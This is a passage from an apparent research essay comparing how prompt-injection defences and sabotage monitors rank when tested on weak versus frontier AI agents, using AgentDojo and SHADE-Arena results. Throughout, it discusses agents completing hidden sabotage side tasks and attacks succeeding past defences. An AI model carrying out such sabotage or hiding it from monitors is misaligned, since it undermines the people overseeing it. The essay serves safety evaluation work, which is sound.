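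| Defence | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPIGuard | 16.2% | 52.7% | 36.4% | 44.9% |
| Progent | 14.0% | 49.8% | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| CapLite | 13.4% | 35.6% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| DRIFT | 12.9% | 48.9% | 73.6% | 77.3% |
| CaMeL | 11.1% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 47.5% |
| No defence, no attack | 17.5% | 66.0% | 93.8% | 90.7% |

The ranking of defences on the smallest model matches the ranking on Qwen3-32B for nine of ten pairs (tau = 0.8), but matches the ranking on Qwen3.6-35B for only three of ten (tau = −0.4). The defence that ranks first on the smallest model ranks last on Qwen3.6-35B.

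The good match is probably partly luck. On Qwen3-1.7B all five defences are within about five points of each other, and the 949 attacked runs come from only 97 tasks, so a new set of tasks could easily change the order.

Size doesn't explain the poor match. Qwen3-32B is nearly as large as Qwen3.6-35B but agrees with it on only four pairs, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B agrees with it on nine. Without interference, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B perform about equally well, and Qwen3-32B scores about 25 points lower. This suggests that a stand-in should match the target's ability on the tasks, whatever its size. But Qwen3.5 is also more closely related to Qwen3.6 than Qwen3 is, which could account for some of the agreement.

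The clearest reversal is between CaMeL and CapLite in Google's Gemma-4 family. CapLite leads on the smallest model, 29.7% to 22.2%, but CaMeL leads on the next, 36.6% to 24.3%, and on the largest, 55.5% to 42.0%. Xu and colleagues describe CaMeL's two leads as statistically significant but make no such claim for CapLite's, so CapLite's lead is less certain.

A weak agent may make a demanding defence look worse than a strong agent would, because it more often fails to do what the defence requires. CaMeL, for example, needs the model to write a working program. The share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% on the smallest Gemma-4 model to 3.3% on the largest. On IBM's Granite-4.2-8B, the share was 68%, and CaMeL's usefulness under attack was 7.3%.

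Other researchers expect or report the same pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will reduce usefulness less as frontier models get better at coding and planning. *APEX* (2026) found that its own defence allowed more useful work, with similar security, when a more capable model ran its components. Across their 15 models, however, Xu and colleagues found no significant relationship between capability and how often the model-written parts failed.

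#### Security rankings

The broad security ranking was more stable than the usefulness ranking. Over 13,935 attacked runs, CapLite let through no attacks and CaMeL 20, compared with 214 for DRIFT, 435 for IPIGuard and 676 for Progent. On 14 of the 15 models, CapLite and CaMeL each let through no more attacks than any of the other three defences. The finer order was less reliable, with Progent letting through more attacks than IPIGuard on nine models and fewer on five. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest agents, IPIGuard let through 71 attacks, more than twice as many as succeeded with no defence.

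Some agents scored well on security because they did little. Under DRIFT, no attacks succeeded on four models, but the agent completed less than 10% of its tasks on each of them. One of the four was the middle-sized Gemma-4 model. On the largest Gemma-4 model, the agent completed 57% of its tasks under DRIFT, and 28 attacks succeeded. Xu and colleagues mark every perfect security score that comes with such low task completion, so that readers don't assume the agent was safe when it was mostly inactive.

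Rankings also vary among more capable agents. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compared two guards on six assistants. One guard resisted attacks slightly better on average, but the other did better on GPT-5.6 Sol. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that adding explicit warnings to the instructions raised one Gemini model's usefulness by 42 points and lowered a Gemma model's by 17.

An agent's own resistance to attacks can also distort a comparison of defences. If the agent already ignores an attack, good and bad defences will look the same because there is nothing left to prevent. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that strong closed models often resist simple attacks but can be more vulnerable than weaker open-weight models to sophisticated ones.

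### What small models predict in machine learning

Developers face a similar problem when they choose training data. They can't afford to train a large model on every candidate dataset, so they train small models on each and assume the best dataset at small scale will also be best at large scale. Researchers have tested this assumption more thoroughly than the similar assumption about safeguards.

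In *DataDecide*, a study mainly from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets, with up to three runs of each combination. They used the ranking of the datasets from models with 150 million parameters to predict the ranking at one billion. They got about 80% of the 300 pairs of datasets right and roughly 60 pairs wrong, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.6.

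The result depended heavily on the test. A ranking is predictable when the datasets' scores are far apart compared with the random variation between runs, and on some tests this was true even with very little computing power. On two coding tests, the small models scored so low that their ranking of the datasets was little better than a guess. Magnusson and colleagues then scored the small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, and agreement rose to about 80%. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests.

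The coding result is a floor effect, and finer scoring fixed it. Partial credit might also fix a floor effect on the main task of a sabotage test, but the mathematics result suggests that it won't always work.

In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that *DataDecide* trained on every dataset with the same settings, whereas a developer would tune the settings to the data. They compared 23 datasets and tuned the large models separately for each. When the small models used the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, the Spearman correlation between their ranking of the datasets and the large models' ranking was below 0.75. With a much lower rate, it was above 0.92. (Spearman correlations are usually higher than tau.) On one small model, a slight change in the learning rate reversed the order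 of two datasets.

Testing safeguards requires similar care. DRIFT's original code expects brackets that small models often leave out, and without them the agent runs no tools. Xu and colleagues fixed this before testing. Otherwise, this formatting problem would have lowered DRIFT's ranking on small models.

*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ranked seven ways of selecting training data on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and on a 7-billion-parameter one. The two rankings agree on the order of 17 of the 21 pairs of methods (Kendall's tau of 0.62), which is close to the *DataDecide* result. The method that ranked first on the small model came second on the large one, only 0.02 points behind, so choosing it would have lowered the score very little.

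*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found a more serious reversal over a much smaller change in size. Repeating the training data 36 times worked better than 24 times for a model with 35 million parameters, but clearly worse for one with 80 million. According to the paper, measuring the small model more precisely doesn't help, because the error comes from how the difference between the two counts changes with model size. Similarly, a thousand extra runs with a weak agent would make its ranking more certain without showing whether that ranking holds for a frontier agent.

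I would not use these studies to predict 80% agreement for safeguards, because the models they compare differ mainly in size and have no reason to work against the test. A saboteur that is better at hiding could affect one safeguard much more than another.

### The case for weak stand-ins

One good reply to these worries is that a developer needs only the order of the safeguards, and rankings hold up better than scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives some support for this. It used small sets of tasks to predict how agents would do on whole benchmarks. When the agents ran in unfamiliar harnesses, the predicted scores became much less accurate, but the best method of selecting tasks still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

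However, Ndzomga ranked agents, many of which differed widely in ability. Safeguards tested on a weak agent can score almost the same, as they did on Qwen3-1.7B, which leaves hardly any ranking to carry over to a strong agent.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) found that the same model was the most secure under each of three levels of defence. This seems more encouraging, but the order of defences could still differ between models. Suppose one model lets through 10% of attacks under defence A and 12% under B, while another lets through 40% under A and 30% under B. The first model is safer under both defences, but A is the better defence for the first model and B for the second.

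Another reply is that broad lessons can hold even if exact rankings don't. The evidence is fairly good where a safeguard's protection doesn't depend on the agent's skill or cooperation. CapLite blocked every attack on all 15 models. *CAITLYN* (2026) tested a different defence with nine models, and at most 3.3% of attacks succeeded on any model, although usefulness ranged from 26% to 60%. Tests with a weak agent could have shown that either defence was secure, but not how much work a strong agent would get done under it.

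The reply is less convincing for a monitor that depends on the agent's habits, such as Qwen3.5-397B's tendency to announce its side task.

Defenders can also point out that weak agents are often already good at the harmful part. Qwen3.5-397B completed three quarters of its side tasks in SHADE-Arena. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B completed the fewest user tasks under attack (14%) of the 19 models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, but had the third-highest attack success rate (30%). That rate is based on a judge model's scoring. A program that looked for concrete traces of harm found them in only 16% of runs, so some of the attacks it counted probably had little effect.

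This addresses the worry that a weak agent gives a safeguard nothing to catch. It doesn't show that the sabotage resembles a frontier agent's, and in the invented example the ranking reversed only because the sabotage differed in skill. A and B could still rank differently when tested with two agents that both complete 75% of their side tasks.

Finally, the strongest open-weight models are improving. Kimi K3 passed almost three times as many main tasks in SHADE-Arena as Qwen3.5-397B, enough that its score was no longer near zero. That is a real gain on a fixed set of tasks, even if closed models improve just as fast. Tests on Kimi K3 also revealed differences between probe designs that had looked equally good on weaker agents. But Kimi K3 is too large for most researchers to retrain, and as frontier agents improve, designers will want harder tasks, which could push the scores of open-weight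 stand-ins back near zero.

### Remedies and their costs

Testing the safeguards on several sizes of model from one family is the least compute-intensive way to look for reversals in their ranking. Xu and colleagues estimate that all their experiments took about 150 GPU-hours, although long sabotage runs on larger models would take far more. In the Gemma-4 family, CaMeL overtakes CapLite at larger model sizes, which a test on the smallest model alone would not have shown.

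A ladder of models from one family doesn't always show a clear trend. In the Qwen3 family, the usefulness ranking on the 1.7-billion-parameter model agrees with the ranking on the 32-billion-parameter model for nine of the ten pairs, but agreement falls to seven pairs for the 4-billion model and six for the 8-billion model, so moving closer in size made the prediction worse. The models also need to differ in ability, and Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-397B barely differ on SHADE-Arena's main tasks. Even a steady trend can reverse beyond the largest model in the family.

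A researcher can instead match the pass rates by giving the weak agent easier main tasks, ideally ones it passes about half the time. Ndzomga recommends using tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. This selection cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the agents' ranking. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that tasks nearly all agents pass, or nearly all fail, provide little information about the ranking.

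Matching requires pilot runs and enough tasks. One of Ndzomga's benchmarks had only four tasks in the right range, and SHADE-Arena has few scenarios. Adding tasks helps only up to a point, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found for agent rankings. Easier tasks may also be shorter, which changes how much ordinary work surrounds the sabotage. Two agents with the same pass rate can still differ greatly in how well they hide the sabotage.

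Setting a minimum main-task pass rate takes almost no extra work, since it uses runs the researcher already has. A 10% minimum in honest SHADE-Arena runs would exclude Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B and keep the larger models. That would remove the worst floor effects, but also the models that take the least compute to retrain.

The researcher should check the pass rate under each safeguard as well as without one. LFM2.5-2.6B, a small model from Liquid AI, completed 72% of its AgentDojo tasks without a safeguard, more than Qwen3-32B did, but only 5% under DRIFT. If the minimum pass rate applied only to the agent without a safeguard, DRIFT's perfect security score on that model would not have been flagged. The researcher should mark such results rather than drop them, because stopping nearly all work is a serious fault that readers should know about. For rescaled usefulness, the minimum should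 apply to the gap between the agent and the trusted model.

Unlike these remedies, a few anchor runs would test the safeguards on a frontier agent. They can be affordable if the researcher first uses weak agents to narrow the choice to two safeguards. Suppose the true detection rates on the frontier agent are 70% and 50%. With about 90 attack runs per safeguard, the researcher would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With only 20 runs each, the difference would usually not be significant, but the better safeguard would still show the higher detection rate nearly nine times in ten. If the true difference were 10 points, the researcher would need about 350 runs per safeguard for the same 80% chance.

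Ndzomga reports that a task on SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $3.26 per attempt, and as much as $32 with the most expensive set-up. At those prices, 180 attack runs would cost between about $600 and $5,800. Honest runs to set the threshold and measure usefulness would add to that. The estimate is rough because sabotage tasks could be longer or shorter.

Money may not be the main obstacle to testing safeguards on a closed model, since refusals and provider filters can interfere with the runs, and outsiders can't test probes on such a model. For monitors that read only the transcript, anchor runs on the frontier agent are the most direct check available. If these runs reverse the order of the top two safeguards, the weak-agent results that ruled out the others are also in doubt, and the researcher should test some of the rejected safeguards on the frontier agent before choosing.
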